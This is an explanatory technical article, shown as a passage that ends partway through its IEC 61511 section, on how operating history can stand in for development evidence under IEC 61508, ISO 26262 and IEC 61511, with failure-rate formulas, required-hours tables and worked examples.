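# How past use counts as safety evidence in ISO 26262, IEC 61511, EN 50128 and IEC 62304

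## What IEC 61508 requires before past use counts

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable equipment working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it in seven parts, and the second edition, from 2010, is in force as of December 2026. Cars (ISO 26262), process plants (IEC 61511), railways (EN 50128) and medical devices (IEC 62304) have their own standards. Under all these standards, the normal way to justify a component is to show that it came from a controlled process of specification, design, review and testing.

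Many useful components were not developed for safety systems. A manufacturer may have sold a controller for years before anyone thought of using it in one, and by then the design records are thin or missing. The manufacturer does have a record of the controller's service. Each standard differs on how far that record can replace the missing development evidence, and IEC 61508 sets numerical criteria for it.

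### Safety functions and the failures that defeat them

A safety function is an action a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state, such as closing a valve when pressure is too high. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), in a definition adapted from IEC 61508, describes a dangerous failure as one that stops the function from working when needed or makes it less likely to work.

Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* lists the limits on dangerous failures for each level. For a function that works continuously or on frequent demand, SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the rate falls tenfold with each higher level. For a function that has to act less than once a year, the limits apply to the probability of failing on demand, which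 is 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ at SIL 1 and falls to 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4.

Random hardware failures come from physical degradation. Their timing is unpredictable, but engineers can measure their rate. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) attributes systematic faults to mistakes made in development. Such a fault is in every copy of the product from the start and causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic.

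This is why the standard relies so heavily on the development process. In the draft third edition of Part 4, IEC (2025) accepts that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, and allows a developer to treat the target rate as achieved after meeting all the standard's requirements. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) find it odd that the safety function has a reliability target but nobody has to demonstrate that its software meets one. Development evidence is therefore itself a proxy for reliability. A service record is an alternative, and it is better in one respect because it concerns how the finished product behaved.

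### Three routes for existing software

Under Clause 7.4.2.12 of Part 3, a developer can justify existing software in three ways. Route 1S, compliant development, applies when the software's makers followed IEC 61508 from the start. Route 2S is proven in use. Route 3S is a later assessment, in which the developer uses analysis and testing to justify software built some other way, and it does not require a service history. In its 2005 explanatory text, preserved in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, IEC already warned readers to distinguish analysis and testing without historical data from proven in use.

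A component is proven in use, in IEC 61508's sense, when an analysis of operating experience with one specific configuration shows that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for every safety function using the component to reach its SIL. The detailed conditions are in clause 7.4.10 of Part 2:

- The component must have a restricted and clearly specified function. The claim extends only to the functions and interfaces that the evidence covers.
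- The record must belong to one specific configuration. Hours that an earlier version ran do not transfer automatically.
- The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Clause 7.4.10.3 requires an impact analysis of every difference. The standard has no list of differences that matter; Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* suggests the temperature range, the clock speed, the power supply and the spread of input values.

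The 2005 text also requires the failure data to have a sound statistical basis and to be collected through an adequate system. The assessment must consider how complex and novel the design is and what a failure would cause.

IEC 61508 also sets three hardware requirements that no record of past use can replace. The developer must meet the architectural constraints, which cap the SIL that can be claimed for a given hardware structure, calculate the rate of dangerous random failures, and follow the rules on what the system does after detecting a fault.

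For software, Route 2S in Part 3 refers to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, but Part 2 excludes software from its scope. IEC tried to fix this with a separate technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016). It sets proven-in-use requirements for software and covers only claims for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The software must have a description that satisfies Part 3's rules for a requirements specification and sets out the previous use. The specification also warns that hidden internal states can change how software executes even when the recorded conditions are identical.

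### How many hours

The numbers are in Annex D of Part 7, which Ladkin and Littlewood quote as offering only "initial guidelines" for people competent in statistics. The derivation is short. Suppose dangerous failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If the true rate were as bad as the target, a clean record of T hours could still turn up by luck, with exactly that probability. Make T long enough that such luck has only a 5% chance, and a clean record gives 95% confidence that the rate is below λ. In general, for a confidence level C,

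T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

Since −ln(0.05) is about 3 and −ln(0.01) about 4.6, the hours needed are 3 or 4.6 times the reciprocal of the target rate. If there have been f failures, the formula becomes

T = χ²(C, 2f + 2) / (2λ)

where χ²(C, 2f + 2) is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability C. With no failures at 95% the value is 5.991, and half of that is again 3. One failure raises it to 9.488, so the record has to be 58% longer. Analog Devices notes that some engineers refuse to use the second formula for systematic failures at all. In their view the developer should fix the cause and start counting again from zero.

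For functions that act on demand, the same reasoning applies with demands in place of hours and a probability per demand in place of λ. Annex D's figures, all for records without a failure, are these:

| SIL | Target per hour | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% | Target per demand | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 10⁻² | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 |
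| 3 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |

Analog Devices converts hours to demands by assuming one demand a year and 10,000 hours in a year, and gets 30,000 demands for SIL 2. This is an arithmetic error, since 30 million hours divided by 10,000 is 3,000, as in the table.

The targets in the table are the strict end of each SIL band. A function with 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour is within SIL 2, but Annex D bases its required hours on 10⁻⁷. Analog Devices suggests that the standard's writers may have been cautious, or may have assumed that the component is only one part of the safety function and is allowed a tenth of its failure budget. Using the lenient end of the band would reduce the required hours by a factor of ten, and published figures differ on which end they use. *Basic requirements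 for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives a minimum of 300,000 hours for SIL 1, which is correct for the lenient end and a tenth of Annex D's figure.

For example, a controller might have 20,000 units in service, each running a continuous safety function for 4,000 hours a year. After five years with no recorded dangerous failures, the fleet has run for 400 million hours. The controller passes the SIL 3 figure at 95% confidence (300 million) but misses it at 99% (460 million). Solving the first formula for C gives 98.2% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸. Reaching the 99% figure would take another nine months without a dangerous failure, while SIL 4 at 95% would take 37.5 years in all. Whether the controller qualifies for SIL 3 therefore depends on which confidence level the assessor accepts, and there is no natural choice. ISO 26262, for cars, uses 70%.

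Those figures cover only operating hours. If the developer justifies the controller's software under IEC TS 61508-3-1, the claim can be no higher than SIL 2. At that level, the controller's operating record is more than eight times as long as 99% confidence requires.

### Does software have a failure rate?

All of this assumes that failures occur at a steady rate, which seems wrong for software because it does not wear out. Analog Devices objects that software failures depend on how many errors the code contains, where they are and which inputs reach them, and very little on elapsed time. An input that triggers an error will cause a failure every time, however long the software has run without receiving it.

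Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, accept the premise and go further, writing that software does not fail at all, since only physical systems can. They treat a program as a fixed mapping from histories of inputs to outputs, in which a small share of the possible histories leads to a wrong output. Although the program is deterministic, its inputs arrive unpredictably, and occasionally one of these bad histories occurs. If each fault is rarely triggered and the faults are independent, then by a limit theorem the combined stream of failures approaches a Poisson process, the mathematical model of events arriving at random at a constant average rate. They compare this to the way sums of many small independent quantities approach a normal distribution.

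Their example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults took effect only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. The fault had been there from the start, but the failures would have looked random to anyone watching the machine.

The reply works only as long as the inputs keep the same character, because the steady rate depends on both the software and its stream of inputs. Most of Schäbe and Braband's conditions follow from this, and the rest are requirements for any good statistical sample. Failing to meet any one of them can invalidate the example controller's result.

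IEC 61508 requires the recorded use to be representative of the intended use and stable over time, and the units to be similar to one another. It excludes ageing because ageing increases the failure rate.

Every failure must be observable and recorded. Analog Devices points out that this is difficult because redundancy elsewhere in a system can hide a failure, users tolerate software glitches without reporting them, and a glitch may disappear before anyone can reproduce it. One missed dangerous failure in the controller's five years would raise the operating hours required for SIL 3 at 95% confidence from 300 million to 474 million, and the claim would fail.

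Records must also cover every hour of use and show when each unit went out of service. Sales figures are a poor substitute, since units can sit in storage as spares. If just over a quarter of the 20,000 controllers had spent the five years in storage, the total would drop below 300 million hours.

A corrected version usually counts as a new component. Suppose the manufacturer fixed a bug in the controller's software at the end of the third year. Only the last two years would then count, which is 160 million hours, enough for SIL 2 but well short of SIL 3. Unfortunately, this means a manufacturer loses hours by repairing faults promptly, but the calculation can't be used to distinguish a good correction from one that introduces a new fault.

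### Ariane 5 and the changed environment

Software that worked in one system can fail in another when its inputs change, as happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. Ariane 5 reused a complete subsystem from Ariane 4, including the software of the inertial reference platform, which measures the rocket's motion. To save computing time, the original programmers had protected only four of seven variables against conversion errors, because they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different flight path with greater horizontal acceleration, and one of the unprotected values, the horizontal bias, went out of range. The primary and back-up computers both crashed, and the autopilot processed their diagnostic output as position and velocity data.

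According to Schäbe and Braband, the Ariane 5 project cut back testing and validation because of an informal proven-in-use argument. Even counting all 116 flights that Ariane 4 made up to 2003, at about an hour each, the operating record comes to about 116 hours, while Annex D gives 3 million hours for SIL 1. More failure-free hours on Ariane 4 trajectories would not have helped, because they would not have included the input that caused the Ariane 5 failure.

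Experts disagree on how closely the new conditions must match the old ones. Schäbe and Braband require only that the assumptions hold approximately and are plausible, while Ladkin and Littlewood want the distribution of inputs to be identical. They point out that some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and that a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The service record would contain no such episodes. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the history. In another case they describe, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

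Hardly any real system can meet the "identical" condition if it is taken literally. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone would demonstrate it for an operating system. But their examples show that two sets of inputs can be alike almost everywhere and still differ in the one place that causes failures. This is why the restricted function in clause 7.4.10 matters. If a controller reads a single pressure sensor, an engineer can list the inputs it might receive, compare the old range with the new, and test the difference. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose operating system, even with a longer log of past use.

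### The third edition

IEC is about to replace the 2010 text. It closed the vote on the third edition of Part 3 on 13 November 2026 and still lists it as in development, with Parts 2 and 7 at the same stage (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

Clause 7 of the new Part 3 incorporates the requirements of IEC TS 61508-3-1, which removes the awkward route through Part 2, and extends them to systematic capability 3 and 4. Systematic capability grades how far a component can be trusted to be free of systematic faults, on the same scale as the SIL. The extension removes the SIL 2 limit on software, so a SIL 3 claim could be made for the example controller's software if it met the added requirements.

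IEC (2026) announces a revised Annex D in Part 7, with new wording, explanations and examples. The draft that IEC (2025) put to the vote retitles the annex "Statistical evaluation techniques for in service software elements". It still has tables of failure-free demands and hours. It also has a section on the conditions under which operating history is an effective guide to future use, and another on cases where the statistical modelling is difficult. IEC (2026) lists no change to proven in use for Part 2, which contains clause 7.4.10.

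## ISO 26262: required hours for each automotive level

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. The second edition, from December 2018, is in force as of December 2026. Clause 14 of Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) contains the rules on service history, which it calls "proven in use", as IEC 61508 does. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), slides from a vehicle-engineering company, gives the end of 2027 as the likely publication date for the third edition. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute, lists the new software part as a working draft, with work begun on 21 October 2024.

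### How a car function gets its level

ISO 26262 replaces SILs with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, the strictest. Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction and score each hazardous event on three scales. Severity goes up to S3, for fatal injuries. Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, up to E4 for situations that arise on nearly every trip. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

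Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the sum of the three scores determines the level. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Braking is ASIL D if the likely injuries from a complete brake failure are fatal (S3), because drivers brake on almost every trip (E4) and can hardly control a car without brakes (C3). For each event, the engineers then write a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as preventing a complete loss of braking.

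ASILs and SILs correspond only roughly. Schlummer's 2012 German dissertation on the car industry's proven-in-use rules, *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie*, compares ASIL A with SIL 1 and spreads B, C and D over SIL 2 and SIL 3. SIL 4 has no counterpart, because ISO 26262 was written on the assumption that a faulty car function could not kill large numbers of people.

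### Building the claim

In Clause 14, the "candidate" is the thing being assessed. It can be a system, a function, a hardware or software component, or a product of the development work, such as a test specification or source code. For example, a manufacturer might want to reuse a component from an older car or buy one that wasn't designed for cars.

Clause 14 is hard to reconcile with the standard's scope, which exempts systems already in production or development when the standard was published. Some experts concluded that the clause could never be applied. Schlummer disagreed, because the clause itself lists cases where it can be used. The scope of the 2018 edition also allows for its use, since it covers alterations to existing systems and their integration with new ones.

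The developer first describes the candidate in both its past and its intended use. The description covers the candidate's specification, interfaces and operating environment, the safety goals it could affect, and the ASILs of those goals. A candidate without an ASIL has to meet the requirements for ASIL D.

Next the developer analyses what has changed. Changes to the candidate include software corrections, new development tools, and new calibration data that could affect a safety goal. Changes to its environment include a new mounting position or an update to a neighbouring component. The developer can disregard a change only after showing that it has no effect on safety. IEC 61508 requires a similar impact analysis but gives less guidance on what to look for.

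The analysis depends on complete configuration and change records. Without them, nobody can tell which operating hours belong to which version, or whether the product now on sale is the same one that accumulated those hours.

The developer then adds up the candidate's operating hours in every vehicle that contains it, whatever the engine or body style. Each unit must have been observed for at least a year of operation, which prevents a manufacturer from reaching the total by running a very large fleet for a few weeks.

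The developer compares these hours with the observable incidents. An observable incident is an event that the manufacturer can observe, that originates in the candidate and that could violate a safety goal, whether or not anyone was hurt. The standard's wording is "potential" to violate a safety goal, which Schlummer finds too vague, since almost any fault has some. Carmakers find incidents mainly in their databases of warranty and goodwill repairs, so they may never see a fault that an independent garage fixes in an older car. The developer has to calculate a separate incident rate for each safety goal.

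Analog Devices notes that the car industry's rate includes both random and systematic failures, while IEC 61508 uses the same mathematics only for systematic ones.

Under clause 14, a successful claim earns proven in use credit. The claim shows that the candidate is at least as safe as if its makers had followed ISO 26262 from the start, so the developer can skip the development work that the evidence replaces. Schildbach describes proven in use as an exceptional way to bypass the whole development process. The credit applies only to the candidate, so a claim for one software component in a braking system doesn't cover the rest of that system.

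### Limits and hours

The limits in clause 14 are part of the requirements, unlike the hours in Annex D of IEC 61508, which are guidelines. The limits below come from a 2010 draft of the first edition, as cited by Schlummer. The last column shows the results of applying the same formula to the provisional limits.

| ASIL | Incident limit per hour | Hours with no incident | Provisional limit per hour | Hours for provisional limit |
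|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 million |
| B | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 40 million |
| C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 40 million |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 400 million |

The 2018 edition uses the same formula and 70% confidence level. Analog Devices applies the formula to a limit of 10⁻⁷ and also gets 12 million hours.

Schildbach gives different limits for the two lower levels, 10⁻⁷ for B and 10⁻⁶ for A, which would cut the required hours by a factor of ten. Schlummer's figures are safer to use because the dissertation reproduces both the standard's limits and its hours, and the two are consistent. Schildbach mentions the limits only in passing, as a series that rises tenfold at every step.

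ISO 26262 requires fewer hours than IEC 61508 for the same target rate because it uses 70% confidence instead of 95%. For a record with no failures, the multiplier −ln(1 − C) is 1.204 at 70% confidence and 2.996 at 95%, which is 2.5 times as much. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore requires 12 million hours under ISO 26262 and 30 million under IEC 61508.

That comparison uses the same target failure rate for both standards, but their targets differ. ISO 26262 limits random hardware failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D, in line with the strict end of SIL 3, but its proven-in-use limit for ASIL D is 10⁻⁹. A component therefore needs 1.2 billion hours for ASIL D at 70% confidence, compared with 300 million for SIL 3 at 95%. The ratio is also four to one between ASIL A and SIL 1. ISO 26262 is the more demanding standard at roughly equivalent levels, despite its lower confidence requirement.

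The example controller has run for 400 million hours without a dangerous failure. If it has also had no lesser incident that could have violated a safety goal, it passes for ASIL B and C with more than three times the required hours. For ASIL D it has only a third of the required hours, which gives 33% confidence that the incident rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The fleet runs 80 million hours a year, so the controller would meet the ASIL D requirement after a total of 15 years in service.

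The provisional limits are for candidates that have not been in service long enough to meet the full limits. They are three times looser, and Schlummer notes that the standard gives no reason for the factor of three. For ASIL D, the exact provisional requirement is 401.3 million hours, so the controller is about six days short. If an assessor rounds 1.204 to 1.2, as the standard does in its own table of hours, the requirement is exactly 400 million hours and the controller just meets it.

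All these figures assume a constant incident rate. Schlummer objects that complex electronics often fail more early in their life, as several field studies have found. If the rate varies, the standard calls for additional measures but does not specify them or explain how to compare a varying rate with a fixed limit. In the dissertation, Schlummer instead proposes estimating how the rate changes over time from the manufacturer's field data and the distances its cars have driven. This seems a clear improvement where the data exist, since clause 14 already requires the developer to analyse them.

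### One failure, and whether to start again

Suppose the example controller has one dangerous failure in its five years of service. At 70% confidence, the multiplier rises from 1.204 to 2.439, so a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour requires 244 million hours. The controller still has enough hours for ASIL B and C. It would also have enough after a second failure, which would raise the requirement to 362 million hours, but not after a third. ASIL D would require 2.4 billion hours, or more than 30 years of service. At IEC 61508's 95% confidence, the 10⁻⁸ target with one failure requires 474 million hours, which is more than the controller has.

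The engineers who would restart the count after a systematic failure reject this calculation because they believe no rate of such failures is acceptable. Analog Devices sees many problems with this position but names only one, which is that engineers often cannot tell whether a field failure was systematic or random, so they do not know when to restart the count.

Schäbe and Braband give an argument for each side. In their Poisson model, a system restarts after a software failure with the fault still in it. Counting the failure is legitimate there because a second failure from the same fault is unlikely enough to ignore. But the model's constant failure rate no longer applies once a bug fix changes the software.

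The two positions therefore apply to different situations. If the manufacturer leaves the software unchanged, the formula with one failure is correct, although an assessor may reasonably ask why a known dangerous fault is still there. If the manufacturer corrects the software, resetting the hours is the sounder rule, and only clause 14's analysis of changes could justify carrying the old hours over.

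The date of the fix determines whether this changes the verdict. If the fix came at the end of the third year, the remaining 160 million hours are enough for ASIL C, but a fix within the last 18 months would leave too few.

### A separate path for existing software

Besides proven in use, older software can be brought into a car under Clause 12 of Part 8, which covers the qualification of software components. However, HORIBA MIRA describes the clause as written for historical use cases. Those involved separate systems, such as brakes or steering, while newer cars run many functions on a few central computers, often with a large operating system underneath.

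ISO added another path in January 2024 with *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8926. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO's final draft, *Road vehicles* (2023), applies this path to off-the-shelf or custom software that was neither built to order nor developed to conform to ISO 26262.

The developer first classifies the software by how uncertain its development history is and how complex it is. A poorly documented process makes systematic faults more likely, and complicated code makes faults harder to find. The developer can measure complexity by counting lines or independent paths through the code, or judge it qualitatively. An organisation may also set a limit above which it advises against using the software. The class determines whether qualification under clause 12 is suitable or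 the software needs additional safety activities.

The developer then does an impact analysis to check that the software provides the functions the new design requires, that the hardware has enough memory and processing power, and that unused features cannot interfere with safety. Class II software also needs a suitability evaluation and then verification in its new use. If the software could fail in significant ways, the developer can add external mechanisms to detect and control those failures.

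Hours in service do not count toward either classification criterion, and the specification has no clause corresponding to clause 14's analysis of field data. A service record would presumably be used as supporting evidence in the suitability evaluation, with no threshold that decides the result. For the example controller, 400 million hours would not make up for missing development records at the classification stage. Its simple function would help more, because simpler software scores better on complexity.

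### Self-driving cars and software that keeps changing

Clause 14 suits a component that stays the same for years. Makers of self-driving cars keep retraining and updating the software, and the cars' functions tend to get high ASILs because there may be no driver able to take control. If a manufacturer updated such a function every month and each car drove an hour a day, it would need 40 million cars to collect 1.2 billion hours on one version. The function still would not qualify, because no car would run the same version for a year.

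Schildbach expected brute-force road testing to fail because it takes an enormous amount of driving and, strictly speaking, nobody may change the system during it. Schildbach also argues that ISO 26262's failure rates are too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles. These rates are targets for the development process, and conventional systems developed under the standard achieve far lower rates.

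Conservative Bayesian inference is one method researchers have found for combining a service record with other evidence. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which few assessors could defend in detail, and updates it as evidence arrives. The conservative version requires only a few partial beliefs and calculates the result for the most pessimistic distribution that fits them.

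In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) apply this to a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes a wrong decision less than about once in 10¹⁰ decisions, and needs 95% confidence in a somewhat looser bound. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from ASIL D.

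They then calculate how many further correct decisions would restore the assessor's confidence after a single error. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before its first error. If the assessor ignores the type of error, roughly 10¹⁰ more are needed. If the analysis separates the two types, the figure is about 10¹³, and even this assumes evidence that neither type can be rarer than some practical minimum. Without that evidence, no number of correct decisions is enough, because the assessor had allowed for the possibility that one type of error almost never happens, and seeing that type suggests that the earlier error-free run was mostly luck. By comparison, Clause 14 doubles the required hours after a first incident of any type.

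Another of their results concerns arguments from failure-free operation, which usually treat each decision as independent of the one before. When the assessor has some doubt about this independence, confidence at first rises with the number of correct decisions, then falls and eventually approaches zero. A very long run without failures may only mean that the car spent a long time in easy conditions.

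Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the driving environment. They also describe earlier work on overcoming that limit. Bishop and colleagues proposed releasing vehicles in stages, so that a small fleet's safe operation supports the next, larger release. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied evidence from before an update to the new version by assuming that the update was an improvement. The old version's service record cannot show that this assumption is true. It is also hard to show by other means for a retrained neural network, which may get better at most situations and worse at a few.

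## IEC 61511: the plant operator's own experience

IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 to the process industries, such as oil refining, chemicals, pharmaceuticals and non-nuclear power generation. The requirements are in the second edition of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016). The version in force as of December 2026 is IEC (2017), which consolidates that edition with an amendment. It has no table of required hours. The company that runs the plant decides whether experience with a device is good enough, and must document why.

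### Devices the plants already knew

A safety instrumented system carries out a plant's safety functions. It consists of sensors, a logic solver and final elements, which are usually valves. For example, a transmitter measures the pressure in a vessel, the logic solver compares the reading with a limit, and if the pressure is too high, a valve closes to stop the flow into the vessel. Cables, power supplies and air lines are also part of the system.

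NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation equipment, says in its notice *NE 130 has been revised* that prior use began as a way to justify devices that did not meet IEC 61508. It considers long experience a very effective protection against systematic faults, especially where a device touches the process fluid. For instance, solids can block the line to a pressure transmitter, or the fluid can freeze in it. NAMUR believes that neither the manufacturer nor a certificate can usually guarantee that a device will suit conditions throughout the industry.

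EEMUA, another association of equipment users, explains that a plant with enough verifiable experience from very similar applications does not have to apply IEC 61508's techniques for avoiding systematic faults.

### Who makes the claim

IEC defines prior use as a user's documented assessment that a device suits a safety instrumented system and can meet the required safety integrity, based on how the device performed in earlier plant installations in similar environments. It contrasts this with proven in use, which rests on the manufacturer's design basis, such as the limits for temperature, vibration and corrosion.

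A transmitter can operate within its design limits on both clean natural gas and dirty refinery gas, but a good record at a plant with clean gas would not support a claim at one with dirty gas. The operating environment also includes maintenance and the quality of the power and air supplies, so even two plants with the same fluid may not be comparable.

Manufacturers cannot use IEC 61511 to claim that their products are suitable, and have to follow IEC 61508 instead. NAMUR warned plant operators that when they buy a "proven-in-use" device, they are still responsible for checking that it suits their process (*Namur highlights 'proven-in-use' safety issue*, Process Engineering, 2010).

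### The evidence in clause 11.5.3

Clause 11.5.3 requires the user to consider how the manufacturer manages quality and configuration. A plant's experience comes from units it already owns, and it is weak evidence about the next delivery if the manufacturer does not control changes to the product.

The user must also identify the device by a specific revision number and put it under management of change, a formal review of every change. If the device changes, the user must assess how significant the change is and justify relying on the earlier experience. The count of past experience does not automatically return to zero, whereas in IEC 61508's statistics it usually does for a corrected version.

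The device must have performed well in similar operating environments. For field devices (the sensors and valves out in the plant), experience outside safety systems also counts, because they usually behave the same way in both roles. However, according to another note in clause 11.5, a valve that moves often can have a different failure rate from one that stands still for long periods. A control valve may move all day, while a shut-off valve may go months before its first command, so a good record in control is weak evidence for shut-off.

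The last requirement is enough experience with the device. Most plants record this experience in a list of approved equipment. They can rely on the list if they keep it up to date, add devices only after enough experience with them, and remove those that perform badly.

The standard does not specify how many operating hours are sufficient at any SIL. It recommends using enough devices, in several installations, for long enough to expose early failures caused by mistakes in specification, handling or installation. It also notes that credible failure statistics typically require much more operating experience than evidence of prior use does. The argument in Annex D of IEC 61508, by contrast, relies entirely on such statistics.

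NAMUR's recommendation NE 130, which comes from the user industry, fills some of the gap. Last revised in July 2023, it offers several ways to qualify a field device, although NAMUR mentions no operating hours in its summary. The version that Process Engineering described in 2010 covered temperature, pressure, flow and level instruments and the associated actuators. It allowed a single device for SIL 2 and required at least two for SIL 3, any one of which could trigger the shutdown.

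### Stricter rules for programmable devices

Clauses 11.5.4 to 11.5.6 add requirements that depend on how freely the user can program the device:

| Programming language | Typical device | Highest SIL through prior use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the user can only adjust settings | Smart pressure transmitter | SIL 3 |
| Limited: the user combines ready-made functions | Programmable logic controller (PLC) | SIL 2 |
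| Full: the user can write almost any program | General-purpose computer | None; IEC 61508 applies |

For a device with a fixed program, the user has to identify every setting that could affect safety, confirm that the defaults are appropriate and show that unused features are unlikely to interfere. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, says in a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis that some transmitters have hundreds of settings. When project teams are asked how they configured a device, he says, they often reply by asking what the default is.

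SIL 3 requires a further assessment of these fixed-program devices. The assessment must show from prior use that the probability of dangerous failure, from random or systematic causes, is low enough. It must also show that the device follows appropriate hardware and software standards and has been used or tested in configurations representative of the intended use.

The requirements for an ordinary PLC are much heavier, even at SIL 1. The user has to understand its unsafe failure modes and configure the system to deal with them. Marszal describes three measures that nearly every such controller needs. A watchdog timer cuts power to the field devices if the program stops running. Each input goes to two channels, and the program compares them. Each output is wired back to an input to confirm that it switched off. The PLC's built-in software also needs a good history in safety applications,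 and the user must protect the controller against unauthorised changes.

For SIL 2, the user must also carry out a formal assessment covering eleven technical measures. These include checking that program steps run in the right order, testing the system while many inputs change at once, and deliberately inserting faults. Marszal estimates that building a rig for the dynamic tests takes hundreds of hours, and that 99% of control engineers could not do the fault insertion, which requires knowledge of the circuit boards. Marszal has done the full assessment for only two companies. One had offshore platforms, where replacing the controllers would have cost far more than the assessment. For new plants, Marszal recommends certified controllers because they cost less than the work of justifying an ordinary one.

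One of the eleven items rules out artificial intelligence and dynamic reconfiguration. The 2003 edition already had this exclusion. Marszal expects the committees to reconsider it over the next decade or so and probably replace it with requirements.

If the user programs a device in a full language, such as C or Java, clause 11.5.6 requires the device to comply with IEC 61508. Marszal takes this to mean that only a certified device is acceptable, which goes further than the text. Clause 12.4.3 of IEC 61511 mentions IEC 61508's proven-in-use route for library functions written in a full language. Service history can therefore still count as evidence, but only under IEC 61508's conditions.

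The example controller's 400 million hours count for little under IEC 61511. If engineers program it in a limited language, prior use can qualify it only up to SIL 2. For a continuous function at that level, the standard's redundancy table requires the system to tolerate one hardware fault, so the plant would need a second controller. Most of the hours would also come from other companies' sites, and the plant would need evidence that conditions there were similar to its own.

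### Sixty transmitters for five years

Suppose a plant has run 60 comparable pressure transmitters continuously for five years without a dangerous failure. That gives 60 × 5 × 8,760, or about 2.6 million, operating hours. By the formula for a failure-free record, the plant can be 95% confident that the dangerous failure rate is below 3 divided by 2.6 million, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

A transmitter in a shutdown function can fail without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. With a test every year, such a failure stays hidden for six months on average. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore the failure rate λ multiplied by half the test interval τ:

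PFD = λτ / 2 = 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.005

IEC 61511 requires at least 70% confidence in reliability data. At that level, the transmitter's probability of failure on demand is 0.002, which is within the SIL 2 band of 0.001 to 0.01. The standard requires no redundancy at SIL 2 for a function that acts less than once a year, so such a function can use a single transmitter.

However, the band applies to the whole safety function. If the valve had the same record, the two devices would use up almost all of the SIL 2 allowance at 95% confidence, leaving almost nothing for the logic solver.

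IEC 61508's Annex D is harder to satisfy. If every yearly test counts as a demand, the plant has 300 of the 3,000 failure-free demands needed for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, which is enough only for SIL 1.

The calculation supports a claim about the failure rate but does not show that the transmitter is free of systematic faults. A systematic failure depends on whether a fault exists and how often its triggering condition occurs. IEC considers both very difficult to estimate from field data and prefers a qualitative approach.

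The transmitter's built-in software could have a fault that makes it freeze when pressure rises unusually fast, which happens only in a runaway chemical reaction. Neither 60 units nor 600 would encounter that condition in five years of normal operation. In the first runaway, every transmitter on the vessel would freeze, including the second one in a redundant pair. Schäbe and Braband's argument for a steady software failure rate does not solve this problem, because a plant's history consists almost entirely of normal operation, while the safety function must work in emergencies.

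The plant therefore also needs the evidence about the manufacturer, the settings and the operating environment. Marszal would probably reject a device if its records showed any sign of a systematic software failure.

### Changes in the second edition

The first edition, IEC (2003), allowed less redundancy for devices with prior use. Sensors and valves normally had to tolerate one hardware fault at SIL 2 and two at SIL 3. The operator could reduce each number by one if it chose the device on the basis of prior use, the device allowed changes only to process-related settings, and a password or jumper protected those settings.

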